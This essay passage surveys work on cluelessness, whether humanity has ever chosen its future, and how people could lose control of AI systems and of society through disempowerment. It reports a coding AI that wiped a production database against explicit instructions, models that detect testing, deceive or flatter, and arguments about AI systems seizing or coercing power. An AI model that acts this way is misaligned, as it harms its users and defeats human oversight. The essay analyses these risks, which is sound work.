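Lenman had anticipated this reply. The reply relies on a principle of indifference, under which people should treat possibilities as equally likely when they have no evidence favouring any of them, and that principle can give contradictory results. If I know only that a book's cover is a single colour, I might divide the possibilities into red and not red, which makes the chance of red one half, or I might list ten colours, which makes it one in ten. Greaves answers that some restricted version of the principle must be right, because doctors rely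 on something like it whenever they draw conclusions from medical trials.

Shiller argues that the effects themselves may dissipate if the world contains genuine chance. Putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck before a fair shuffle doesn't change the odds of drawing any particular card afterwards. Similarly, the bandit's mercy may have made Hitler's birth possible without making it more likely that the 20th century would produce someone like him.

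*Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (Friederich, 2025) offers a reply that connects more directly with control. Friederich calls a causal link sensitive if small changes in circumstances would break it. Flicking a switch turns on a lamp whatever the weather and whoever is in the room, so this link is fairly insensitive. Helping a woman across the road leads to the birth of a particular child only if countless other things happen exactly as they did, so singling out the help as the cause is arbitrary.

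Control requires reliability, so people can't control effects that depend on very sensitive causal links. Even when a link is insensitive, they also need to know what their choices would do. Friederich imagines a traveller, Alice, who must catch a boat and reaches a fork in the road with no signpost. Her choice will determine whether she catches the boat, but she can't control the outcome because she has no idea which road leads to the harbour.

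The mosquito nets raise a harder problem, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness. Saving children's lives may make the population larger, and there are serious arguments both that this would be bad for the world and that it would be good. Donations from abroad might also make governments less inclined to run decent health services. These considerations don't come in matching pairs like the stories about the dictator, so they can't simply balance out.

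*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this by comparing the nets with a charity that grants wishes to critically ill children. In the example, the nets are worth 10 to a child who would otherwise die of malaria, and a wish is worth 1 to the child who gets it. Future generations lose 100 if the world runs out of resources and gain 50 if it doesn't. The chance of running out is 30 per cent if the donor pays for the wish, and between 30 and 80 per cent if the donor pays for nets. The wish then has an expected value of 6, while the expected value of the nets could be anywhere from −60 to 15, so the donor can't say which is better.

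Kollin and colleagues suggest setting aside the people the donor is clueless about and deciding based on everyone else. This favors the nets by 10 to 1. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends a version of this idea on the grounds that reasons to help come from individual people. The essay shared second place in an August 2026 competition for the best responses to cluelessness, which drew 76 entries. But *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that none of the winning entries significantly changed the judges' minds. One judge, Anthony DiGiovanni, who helped develop bracketing, doubts that it will give much guidance in practice, because a donation to the malaria charity seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

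All of this makes it hard to know whether a donation improves the world overall, but not whether a child sleeps under a net tonight, which the donor can bring about fairly reliably. Premise 2 is false if it covers everything a person causes, but within limits it is true of foreseeable effects on particular people.

Cluelessness is no less a problem for influence over society than for control over one's own life. Friederich argues that deliberate attempts to improve the long-term future are especially likely to backfire. Greaves lists going to war and raising taxes among the decisions cluelessness affects, along with choosing a degree, taking a job and having children. People make these personal choices without knowing whether the alternative would have turned out better, and most don't conclude that they have no control over their lives.

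## Whether humanity has ever chosen its course

The voters of Upper Sandusky together controlled whether their city would have a data centre, although no single voter did. If humanity controls its future in the same way, AI could take an enormous amount of control from humanity as a whole even if each person lost very little. If humanity has never had this control, the reassuring argument looks stronger, because people have no collective control to lose either.

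AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that, in a fairly strong sense, humanity has never controlled its future. Ten thousand years ago, most people lived by hunting and gathering. Nobody decided that farming would replace this way of life, or that states, slavery, more disease and stricter hierarchies would follow. Nobody seems to have chosen the modern world either, or even understood it as it emerged. Garfinkel thinks no generation really gets to choose the future as long as competition is strong or societies drift at random, although a small group such as the early Christians sometimes has a lasting influence.

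One reader objected that culture can also matter a great deal. For centuries, far more people have been vegetarian in India than in southern China, where the climate and crops are similar. Garfinkel agreed that such differences can last, but guessed that technology and economics explain more than half of how much the average society changed between 10,000 BC and AD 1000. The Indian case is still awkward for his view because, unlike the first farmers, the religious teachers who urged people not to kill animals aimed at a lasting change and partly achieved it.

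### What people could lose if they never had control

If humanity never controlled its future, "losing control of the future" must mean something else. Garfinkel suggests three clearer versions of the worry.

One is that even the most powerful people could end up with unusually little influence over their own lives and the world around them. He compares this with the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in pods and feed them a simulated world. The people in the pods may have only slightly less control over the far future than hunter-gatherers had 20,000 years ago, since the hunter-gatherers had almost none, but they have much less control over their own lives. Premise 4 describes a future in which people lose influence over society but keep their personal agency, whereas personal agency is the main thing people lose in *The Matrix*. Most of them never notice because the simulation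 gives them choices all day.

Future people could also be unusually dissatisfied with their world. This worry isn't strictly about control, since people can be content with a future they had no part in choosing, or hate one they chose.

In Garfinkel's last version, humanity may soon have a rare opportunity to take control of its future, by coordinating closely and then locking some things in, but could miss it. He adds that missing it would be bad only if the people in charge at the time would have chosen something better than the default outcome.

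All three could happen even if engineers solve the alignment problem and get AI systems to do what their makers or users intend. Perfectly obedient systems could still serve governments that fail to agree.

### How competition can decide instead

Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023), explains how the world can change enormously without anyone choosing the change. He calls this an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen.

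Farming is his main example. An acre of crops feeds more people than an acre of forest, so farming communities grew larger than bands of hunter-gatherers. When growing populations fought over land, the farmers tended to win. The hunter-gatherers then had to move away, die or take up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer. Even a slight advantage is enough, because if the number of farmers grows just 0.1 per cent a year faster than that of hunter-gatherers, the ratio between them nearly triples in 1,000 years and rises about 150-fold in 5,000.

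Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond therefore called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody decided to adopt it. He concedes in Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* that no early farmers left memoirs saying what they would have preferred. The evidence that they would have chosen differently is therefore indirect, but there is much better evidence that they couldn't have chosen, since Stone Age people had no means of coordinating across a continent.

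Assadi's definition is about what people would have chosen beforehand, which matters because competition can also change what people want. If software minds one day do most of the world's work, and employers copy the hardest workers most, then after many rounds most minds might love work and have no interest in music. They might be delighted with their world, though almost nobody alive before the process began would have chosen it. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, such minds might stop being conscious because consciousness didn't help them compete.

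Modern societies don't seem to be shaped by competition alone. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and cheap energy would help them compete. Constitutions and religions last for centuries without obviously being the most competitive ones available. But Assadi suspects that this freedom is temporary. People can afford expensive preferences because economies are growing faster than populations. If growth ever reaches its physical limits, populations could catch up and push incomes back towards subsistence. Technology also now changes conditions too quickly for competition to weed out less efficient institutions, but that protection will end if technology stops advancing.

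### Three ways out, and reasons to doubt them

Assadi identifies three things that could stop competition from deciding the future, and he isn't confident in any of them.

A world government could ban practices that nobody wants but that give an advantage to those who adopt them. No state has ever ruled the whole world, though political units have grown over the millennia from bands to superpowers, which might suggest that a world government comes next. One might form if countries gradually ceded power to international bodies, or if one country conquered the others. Britain's share of the world economy rose from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent after its industrial revolution. A similar leap could take the United States or China from about 15 per cent to 95 per cent, unless rivals made the same leap at about the same time. But even a very poor country with nuclear weapons, such as North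 Korea, can deter a rich one. A world government might collapse, and even one that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time Earth can still support life. A lasting world government might also be a tyranny, with no free country left for its subjects to flee to or learn from.

Separate states could also agree to restrain themselves without a common government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along by one spot every day. They didn't need police, because anyone who found someone else in his spot had every reason to complain. States find this harder because they can't easily prove what they have or bind themselves to keep a promise. Technology might help, for example with reliable lie detectors or robots that two rivals build together to enforce a treaty, but it might help cheats just as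 much. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write innocent-looking software for inspecting nuclear warheads that would secretly pass fakes. The winning program could mistake an object with very little nuclear material for a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

The remaining possibility is that defence becomes so much easier than attack that groups can ignore their competitors. Some hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands still live much as their ancestors did, because for most of history farmers couldn't reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing can travel between them. Nobody knows whether technology will favour defence before then, and a group would have to survive the competition until it was safe enough to live as it liked.

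If an evolutionary future is inevitable without at least one of these, its probability has a minimum:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

If each of the three ways out has a 50 per cent chance of appearing when the others have failed, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5 per cent. If each has an 80 per cent chance, the minimum falls to 0.8 per cent. These figures assume that humanity does not first go extinct or lose power to uncontrolled AI. The three failures are also not independent, because the mistrust that prevents a world government makes treaties harder too.

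The true probability could be well above the minimum, because a world government might fail to choose a direction, or choose one and get something else. Assadi deliberately leaves open whether anyone could know enough to choose the distant future, and the problem of cluelessness suggests this lack of knowledge is a serious obstacle.

### What people have chosen together

Farming spread when nobody could coordinate across continents. Now that governments can, their record shows how much control humanity has gained.

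Smallpox still infected more than 10 million people a year when the World Health Organization stepped up its eradication campaign in 1967. Health workers searched for outbreaks, vaccinated the people around each case, then checked whether the disease had stopped spreading. The last natural infection was in Somalia in 1977. Humanity set a goal that would not have come about by itself and achieved it completely, and the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on it during the Cold War. This was real control, but over only one disease, and no country gained anything by letting its own people catch it. Countries still competed where they had something to gain. According to Ken Alibek, a scientist who helped run the Soviet biological weapons programme, the Soviet Union later produced tonnes of the virus for use in war.

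The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, was harder to achieve because companies made money from the chemicals. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and richer members later paid poorer ones to switch. Every country eventually joined, and the world has phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals. When scientists noticed in 2018 that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. So the world can detect and correct cheating, at least for one group of chemicals with affordable substitutes. Governments were less good at anticipating problems, as some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases that they had to agree in 2016 to cut as well.

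Nuclear weapons were a much harder test. In June 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority take charge of dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. An earlier American draft had relied more on openness and cooperation than on punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the plan, but Baruch wanted punishments that no country could veto. His plan required the Soviet Union to accept intrusive inspections in return for an American promise to give up its bombs eventually. The Soviet Union proposed banning the weapons first. The talks had failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

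Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that any one of several causes was enough to make the plan fail, including years of growing mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. Some of its supporters were also half-hearted or cynical. Still, influential people in the only country that had the bomb, the most powerful weapon ever made, seriously considered giving it up, and for a while this was official government policy. Garfinkel uses the plan as his example of a missed chance to take control, because its failure had much more to do with politics than with the design of the bomb.

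Governments later adopted weaker controls. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites but can't force a country to disarm. John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that partial, targeted measures may be far more feasible than a powerful monopoly, for AI as well as for nuclear weapons. The nuclear measures have given humanity some control over how many countries get nuclear weapons, but very little over what those countries do with them.

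The successes came mostly where restraint required little sacrifice, as Assadi's account predicts. The best counterexample is Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that the campaign cost Britain about 1.8 per cent of its national income a year for 60 years. Britain gave up a profitable practice and used its navy to make others give it up too. It could do this because no rival navy came close to matching its own, so even this choice depended on a lack of serious competition.

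Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is more optimistic than Garfinkel about how much people steer the future today. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he calls humans thinking and talking about the future they want "a powerful force that is able to steer our trajectory". The campaigns against smallpox, CFCs and the slave trade all began this way. They support his view if steering means deliberately changing important parts of the future, but none of them set the direction of civilisation as a whole.

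### A first and last chance

Several readers told Garfinkel that humanity could still lose *potential* control, the chance of choosing its future one day. For humanity as a whole, this answers the reassuring argument that we can't lose control we never had. A small chance of something very valuable can itself be worth a lot, which is why a tiny chance of deciding an election can be worth $1,250. If humanity would otherwise have had a 10 per cent chance of gaining control and using it well, losing that chance would be a terrible loss for the same reason.

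One reader made the stronger claim that AI will take control one way or another, so deciding how that happens is humanity's first and last chance to control its future. The reader acknowledged that this claim is less likely to be true, because it requires that no other chance will come, but thought it might matter enough to justify betting most AI risk work on it.

Assadi gives some reasons to take the idea seriously. Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. An AI system doesn't age, and it can keep exact copies of its goals and restore them if they drift. People could therefore have such systems pursue a goal for an extremely long time. This would be a new kind of control, but it could prevent anyone from choosing again. The argument is weaker if AI systems turn out to be hard to understand or keep stable, or if competition between them continues.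 By Assadi's definition, humanity would have chosen its future even if only a small group picked the goals, which is not what most people hope for when they want humanity to be in control.

### The Choice Transition

*The Choice Transition* (Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D, 2024) describes how humanity or someone else could start choosing the course of history. It presents history so far as a series of blind forces. Physics gave rise to life, and evolution to human culture, without aiming to. Even clever people mostly served these forces without seeing them, as when they made cheese for thousands of years without knowing about bacteria. People can now plan a building or a vaccination campaign, but markets, arms races and other forces that nobody chose still do much to shape the world. For example, the market has met many people's demand for meat with factory farming, which many of them find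 repugnant.

The Choice Transition is the process by which somebody becomes able to steer which new forces emerge, and so to stay in control from then on. Like the Industrial Revolution, it wouldn't happen at a single moment. It requires foresight, concern for the long run, and the ability to coordinate. A group without foresight will keep producing surprises, as governments did when they replaced CFCs with greenhouse gases. A group that can see far ahead but cares only about the next election won't use what it sees. And people who have foresight and care about the long run may still end up in an arms race if they can't coordinate. Humanity already has a little of each, so Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D see the shortfall as a matter of degree.

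The group in control wouldn't need to be all-powerful or agree on everything. A democracy with well-informed voters could make the transition and go on arguing about nearly everything, as long as it could spot dangerous new pressures and deal with them in time.

AI could help people predict the consequences of their plans. But it could also speed up research so much that the world changes faster than anyone can follow. Some groups might learn to steer these changes while others are more confused than ever.

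The effect on how much people care about the long run is harder to predict. People who care about it have more reason than others to shape what future people and AI systems want, so their values may spread. But companies can be decent today partly because their competitors also employ people with consciences and can't expand overnight. AI-run companies might have neither limitation, so a firm that cared about anything besides growth might not survive. Christiano adds that machine learning favours goals that are easy to measure, so it may be much better at reducing reported crime than actual crime.

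Coordination could improve the most. Negotiations take a lot of time, but AI assistants could conduct thousands at once and bring people only the agreements that need their approval. Rival governments could show their secrets to AI negotiators and delete the negotiators afterwards, or use AI inspectors that check for weapons and reveal nothing else. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (Cotton-Barratt et al., 2026) proposes building such tools deliberately, along with others that track how reliable sources are and point out manipulative rhetoric. AI might also make coordination easier by concentrating power, since fewer people would then have to agree. But AI could also make lies more convincing and give every government more to gain from breaking an agreement.

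Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D think it very likely that somebody will eventually make this transition, whether a world republic, a dictator or a group of AI systems. A commenter on *Decoupling deliberation from competition* worries that if humanity escaped competition, it might gain control but get worse at using it. The commenter argues that modern standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because Europeans conquered other people or because others adopted them to avoid conquest. Perhaps few people know how to reason well together without competition to punish their mistakes.

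### One generation's control over the next

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the writer C. S. Lewis argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. A government that controls the radio, for example, gains power that its listeners don't. Lewis thought people overlook that this also happens between generations. Each generation has some power over later ones and resists some of what its ancestors planned. He argued that if one generation learned to make its descendants whatever it pleased, all later people would be weaker than their ancestors, however advanced their machines. Only a small minority of that generation would make the choices. Because they would see every moral standard as just something they could engineer, they would have only their own impulses to guide them.

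In the LessWrong discussion of *The Choice Transition*, one of its authors replies that the transition requires only the ability to steer the dynamics that emerge when people interact, such as arms races, not a ruling minority or perfect control over future people. A generation could use this ability to protect its successors from pressures that none of them would want, and leave them free to decide the rest.

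That deals with Lewis's worst case, but even well-meant decisions can bind people who had no say in them. The US Constitution gives each state two senators, and its drafters added that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. More than two centuries later, California has over 60 times as many people as Wyoming but the same number of senators, so the drafters' lasting control over the Senate leaves today's Californians with less.

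*Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that people should manage the far future by adapting existing liberal institutions. It warns that grander schemes, such as a "long reflection" in which humanity works out its values before doing anything irreversible, sound liberal in the abstract but could become illiberal in practice. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests making any new form of global governance explicitly temporary. Later generations could then reject an arrangement they disliked, but competition could return each time one expired.

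## Losing control to AI: of the systems and of society

Most official warnings about "loss of control" to AI concern systems that people can no longer constrain. But people could also lose control of society, in the sense that they no longer get what they care about from their economies and governments, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. The reassuring argument is about influence over society, so evidence about AI systems that people can't constrain bears on it only indirectly.

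### Losing control of AI systems

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". For this to happen, the systems would need the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and someone would have to deploy them where they had the opportunity. The report, published in February 2026, found early signs of the relevant abilities in existing systems, but not at levels that would make loss of control possible.

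The European Union's code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI sets a lower threshold for loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the code's definition, which requires only that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use a real case to show how the definitions differ. A coding AI wiped an entire production database after its user had explicitly told it not to change anything. This was a loss of control by the EU's definition, because the user couldn't reliably direct the system. It doesn't meet the International AI Safety Report's standard, because the people in charge easily regained control. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a still broader definition,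 which includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions.

These definitions differ on how bad a failure must be and how long it must last, but they all start with an AI system that people fail to constrain. The AI companies' safety policies that Chin and colleagues survey start there too. Google DeepMind looks for models that could undermine human control. Meta worries about losing its ability to understand and oversee its systems, for example because a model can tell when someone is testing it. xAI measures tendencies such as deception and flattery.

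Stix and colleagues searched 130 works for descriptions of loss of control and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 had enough detail for them to estimate the economic damage. The estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion, and four of the 12 scenarios ended in human extinction. They left out human disempowerment because they considered it too uncertain. They would have had trouble rating it anyway, because a scale of economic damage can't capture a future in which the economy booms while people lose their say in it.

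Some definitions of loss of control are broader. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "passively ceding control" as well as AI systems that actively resist it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually, as models come to influence social and economic decisions.

More often, experts classify the two kinds of loss separately. The International AI Safety Report treats loss of control as a malfunction, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. It classes threats to human autonomy, along with effects on jobs, as systemic risks, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Anderson, Bengio and colleagues also distinguish AI's risks to democratic and social institutions from loss-of-control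 scenarios.

Losing control of AI systems is different from losing control of society, and the difference matters when weighing the evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only weak plausibility for loss-of-control scenarios, though it recommends continued monitoring as systems become more autonomous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* points to evidence that today's systems already use their limited abilities to undermine control in certain situations. But even conclusive proof that AI systems will always obey wouldn't show that people will keep their influence over society.

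### One loss without the other

The wiped database shows that people can lose control of an AI system without losing any control of society. The incident harmed one user but did not affect elections, wages or laws.

People could keep control of their AI systems and still lose control over how society works, for example in hiring. Suppose an applicant tells an AI system to send 500 tailored applications, and an employer tells another to reject all but 20 of the thousands that arrive. Both systems do what their users want, and either user can switch theirs off. But soon every application looks excellent, so employers can't tell who would be good at the job, and good applicants can't get anyone to read their letters. An applicant who gives up the AI sends five letters while everyone else sends 500. Competition therefore keeps applicants and employers using systems that have made hiring worse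 for everyone.

Chin and colleagues argue that the important question is whether people can get what they want. They point out that a farmer who can't cook will go hungry even after a great harvest. People might also keep control over the things they care about without directly controlling the AI systems that help provide them, much as most people eat every day without controlling any farms.

### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

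Bales distinguishes three things that could happen to people if AI systems seized power, and each affects a different kind of control.

Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people and can get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't. Power over people can be legitimate. A basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays, but the players consent and the coach uses the power to help them. In the sense that matters most for the reassuring argument, domination doesn't require anyone to use the power. A king who could imprison anyone he liked would dominate his subjects even if he had never imprisoned anybody. Their personal agency might be intact, but they would keep it only as long as he let them.

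Incapacitation removes personal agency itself. People can no longer get food and shelter, form friendships or build a life they want.

Disenfranchisement removes humanity's influence over the shape of civilisation, so humanity has no collective control and cannot gain it later. Humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense if a single human dictator ruled the world, because a human would still be making the decisions. Almost everyone could therefore lose their influence over society without humanity being disenfranchised.

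Bales gives an example of extreme disenfranchisement without incapacitation. Humans keep most of Earth's resources, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. The AI systems might leave Earth alone because they care slightly about humans, or because humans have weapons that make conquest too risky. Humanity would have almost no say in what that civilisation became, but people on Earth could still run their own lives. They could also keep influencing their own countries, which makes this future gentler than the one premise 4 describes.

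Bales argues that people would not necessarily lose power if AI systems gained it, and that assuming they would confuses two meanings of the word. Someone who gains illegitimate power *over* other people does so at their expense. Gaining the power *to* do things may take nothing from others, as when a researcher gets rich by curing cancer and the patients become more capable too. The standard argument that AI systems will seek power is that resources such as money and equipment are useful for almost any goal, which is an argument about power to do things. Showing that humans would lose out requires more assumptions.

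One assumption is about how ambitious the systems' goals are. A system that only has to advise on one share trade within the next minute would gain little from controlling civilisation, but one that tries to make as much money as possible, with no limit on how or when, might take resources that people need to live.

Another assumption is that force would work better than trade. An AI system that wants people's labour could hire them, which is less risky than threatening them and might improve their lives. A system that was too weak couldn't coerce anyone, while a sufficiently capable one would have little use for human workers and little reason to fear them. Coercion therefore makes most sense for systems between these extremes, in what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone". An AI system that simply takes the resources people depend on doesn't need to be in this zone.

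Bales concludes that radical disempowerment is fairly likely if all the strongest assumptions hold, but that the arguments for those assumptions are speculative. He does not examine whether many systems with modest goals could together produce the same result as one very ambitious system, because modelling their interactions would require a separate paper.

### How people could lose influence gradually

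In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose their influence over society without any AI system seizing power. They begin by explaining why societies serve human interests now.

People have explicit influence over society when they vote for politicians or choose which products to buy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people also have implicit influence, because economies, states and cultures need human participation to work. More than four-fifths of US federal revenue comes from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, so the government has a strong reason to want its citizens to be healthy, educated and employed. Even a dictator who cares nothing for his subjects needs miners fit enough to mine and soldiers who will obey orders.

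Implicit influence can help people who have no vote. When Britain was recruiting for the Boer War, army doctors rejected a large share of volunteers as physically unfit. A government committee investigated in 1904, and in 1906 Parliament allowed local councils to provide school meals. The government had a reason to feed children because it might later need them as soldiers.

Disempowerment starts when AI systems can do people's jobs better and more cheaply. A company that replaces its clerks can undercut one that doesn't, and the same later applies to managers. Governments face similar pressure to replace officials and soldiers. AI systems also produce more of the culture, and some people prefer them as companions. People can lose their influence without anyone intending it, because organisations that keep humans in these roles tend to lose out to those that don't.

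People's implicit influence over a state weakens if the state gets most of its revenue by taxing AI companies, because it then has much less to gain from an educated population. A state that uses AI to keep order also doesn't have to worry that the police will sympathise with a crowd.

Explicit influence weakens too, although nobody formally abolishes it. People who earn less buy less, so producers have less reason to care what they want. Elections continue, but ministers rely on AI systems for advice they can't check. Governments might also use AI to watch and persuade citizens more effectively than any past government.

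People might try to use one part of society to protect another. Suppose voters demand a tax on automation to save human jobs. The companies that profit from automation can spend some of their growing wealth on lobbying and on media that make the tax unpopular. The government hesitates because it now depends on those companies for revenue and countries without the tax are growing faster. By the next election, voters have less money to campaign with, and more of what they know about the tax comes from AI systems.

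Kulveit and colleagues think this could eventually leave people without the resources they need to live well, and perhaps lead to extinction. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this. Making every AI system do what its designer intends would not be enough, because designers and users face the same competitive pressure.

Oil-rich countries partly test the claim about implicit influence, since their governments can raise money without much work from most citizens. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no sign that oil made them less democratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it still is. So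 a government can stop depending on ordinary taxpayers without ignoring them, at least where institutions are strong. The test is only partial because every oil state has still needed human officials and soldiers.

### Why each person might notice very little

Premise 1 could be true throughout this process, because jobs and taxes, like votes, give people influence collectively but hardly any individually. When a clerk loses a job, the economy doesn't lose anyone it depended on, since somebody else could have done the work. A government would not notice if one taxpayer stopped paying, but it could not survive if they all did. People can therefore lose nearly all of their collective influence while each individual loses almost no measurable influence.

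Many people might also feel better off while this happens. Each replacement makes something cheaper or more convenient, and customers who choose it are usually right that it serves them better. The harms appear only once most people have made the same choice, and by then no individual can avoid them by choosing differently.

The account also avoids Garfinkel's objection that humanity has never controlled its future. Drivers don't choose how much traffic is on the ring road, but the city resurfaces the road and times the signals to suit them because they use it. If driverless lorries made up 99 per cent of the traffic, the city might reasonably redesign the road for the lorries. The drivers would then have lost something important, even though they never controlled the traffic. Similarly, industrial society's need for workers and soldiers kept it somewhat responsive to human interests without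 anyone having to choose its direction.

This answers the reassuring argument's first reason for thinking the loss is small, but only if people's implicit influence is mainly what keeps societies humane. If laws, habits and rulers' consciences would keep them humane anyway, people could become unnecessary to the economy and lose much less.

### Counting who can decide

When people don't notice that they are losing control, they need a way to measure the loss. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a measure based on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. They model decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a choice if all their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any member would make it no longer decisive.

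Take a committee of five that decides by majority vote. Any three members can settle a question, and there are C(5, 3) = 10 ways to choose three people from five, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions. Now suppose it replaces its members one by one with AI systems that have full voting rights:

| AI members | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
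| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first replacement removes six of the ten coalitions in which humans can decide by themselves, although humans still hold four of the five seats. After the third, the AI systems can make every decision by themselves, and the humans need at least one AI system's agreement to make any. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. They argue that the same metrics can apply to many decision-making processes and can show when change is speeding up.

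The committee example illustrates what they call AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems become members of the groups that make decisions. In human disenfranchisement, an organisation removes people from decisions, for example by replacing the whole committee with one manager who uses an AI system.

They call their third mechanism agenda control, and Boudreaux told RAND that it is the most subtle. Suppose five people award a research grant, but an AI system first cuts 200 applications down to three. The humans still cast all the votes, so counting who votes would show no change. Yet they can't choose any of the other 197 applicants and may never learn what those people proposed.

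The model also has an end state, in which there is only one minimal coalition and it is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux treat this as the point of irreversibility and suggest monitoring how close a society is to it. But the number of coalitions alone doesn't show that something has gone wrong. A committee that requires unanimity also has just one minimal coalition, made up of all its members, and they still have power. It matters far more who belongs to the coalition and whether anyone outside it could ever change the rules.

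Boudreaux gives practical reasons for thinking people couldn't recover control. If AI systems held all the power, they would have to agree to give it back. People might have lost the skills to take over, and removing AI systems from thousands of organisations would be expensive and complicated. These reasons are plausible, but they are empirical claims, which the mathematics of coalitions can't prove.

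Nobody has yet used the model to estimate how far the process has gone in a real country. In June 2026, Boudreaux said that the team was developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models affect human decision-making. He suggested tracking how often people override an AI system's recommendations and how much time they have to decide. The override rate will be hard to interpret. If doctors reject an AI system's advice 20 per cent of the time one year and 2 per cent the next, they may have stopped thinking about the advice, or it may have improved.

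*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates how governments could lose control to AI. In the simulation, AI systems draw governments' attention to whatever crisis is most visible. Governments move their experts from long-term planning to emergencies and lose the ability to plan, so they leave more decisions to AI. Human institutions pass the point of no return in 15 to 20 years without countermeasures, and in 25 to 35 years with countermeasures such as a formal way to contest AI decisions. These figures illustrate how the equations behave and are not forecasts for real governments. They show that a safeguard can delay the decline without stopping it, provided that the decline really does reinforce itself.

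### Whether people would push back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) doubts that people would keep losing influence so smoothly, and criticises accounts of gradual loss, including Kulveit and colleagues', for treating technology as the force that drives history and leaving out much of what people do in response. In these accounts, feedback only makes things worse. Losing influence causes people to lose more of it, but they don't form movements, fight over the technology or change their minds about it.

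How people interpret a technology can matter as much as what it does. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they will withdraw their money and make it fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them unnecessary may organise against it long before it does. Jedlička adds that countries may adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so one that regrets its choices could still learn from another. The process could therefore branch or even reverse, whereas accounts of gradual disempowerment expect a steady loss of control.

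The data centre votes of November 2026 are good evidence for this because they took place before AI could do most people's jobs. Jedlička's objection is strongest against models that explicitly assume no outside interference, including one the paper discusses.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated the question of why people wouldn't notice the problem and coordinate to stop it. They reply that the pressures on the economy, the state and culture spill over into one another, so people may find that the institutions they would use to resist have already changed. The votes that kept data centres out of some towns offer some support for this reply, since those towns still had no say in how quickly the country built AI.

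Jedlička instead predicts a "social singularity", a sudden break in society that the expectation of advanced AI could cause before the technology arrives. People might defend their influence successfully, but they might also end up in severe conflict over it. The critique therefore makes a quiet, steady decline seem less likely, but it doesn't show that people would keep their influence.

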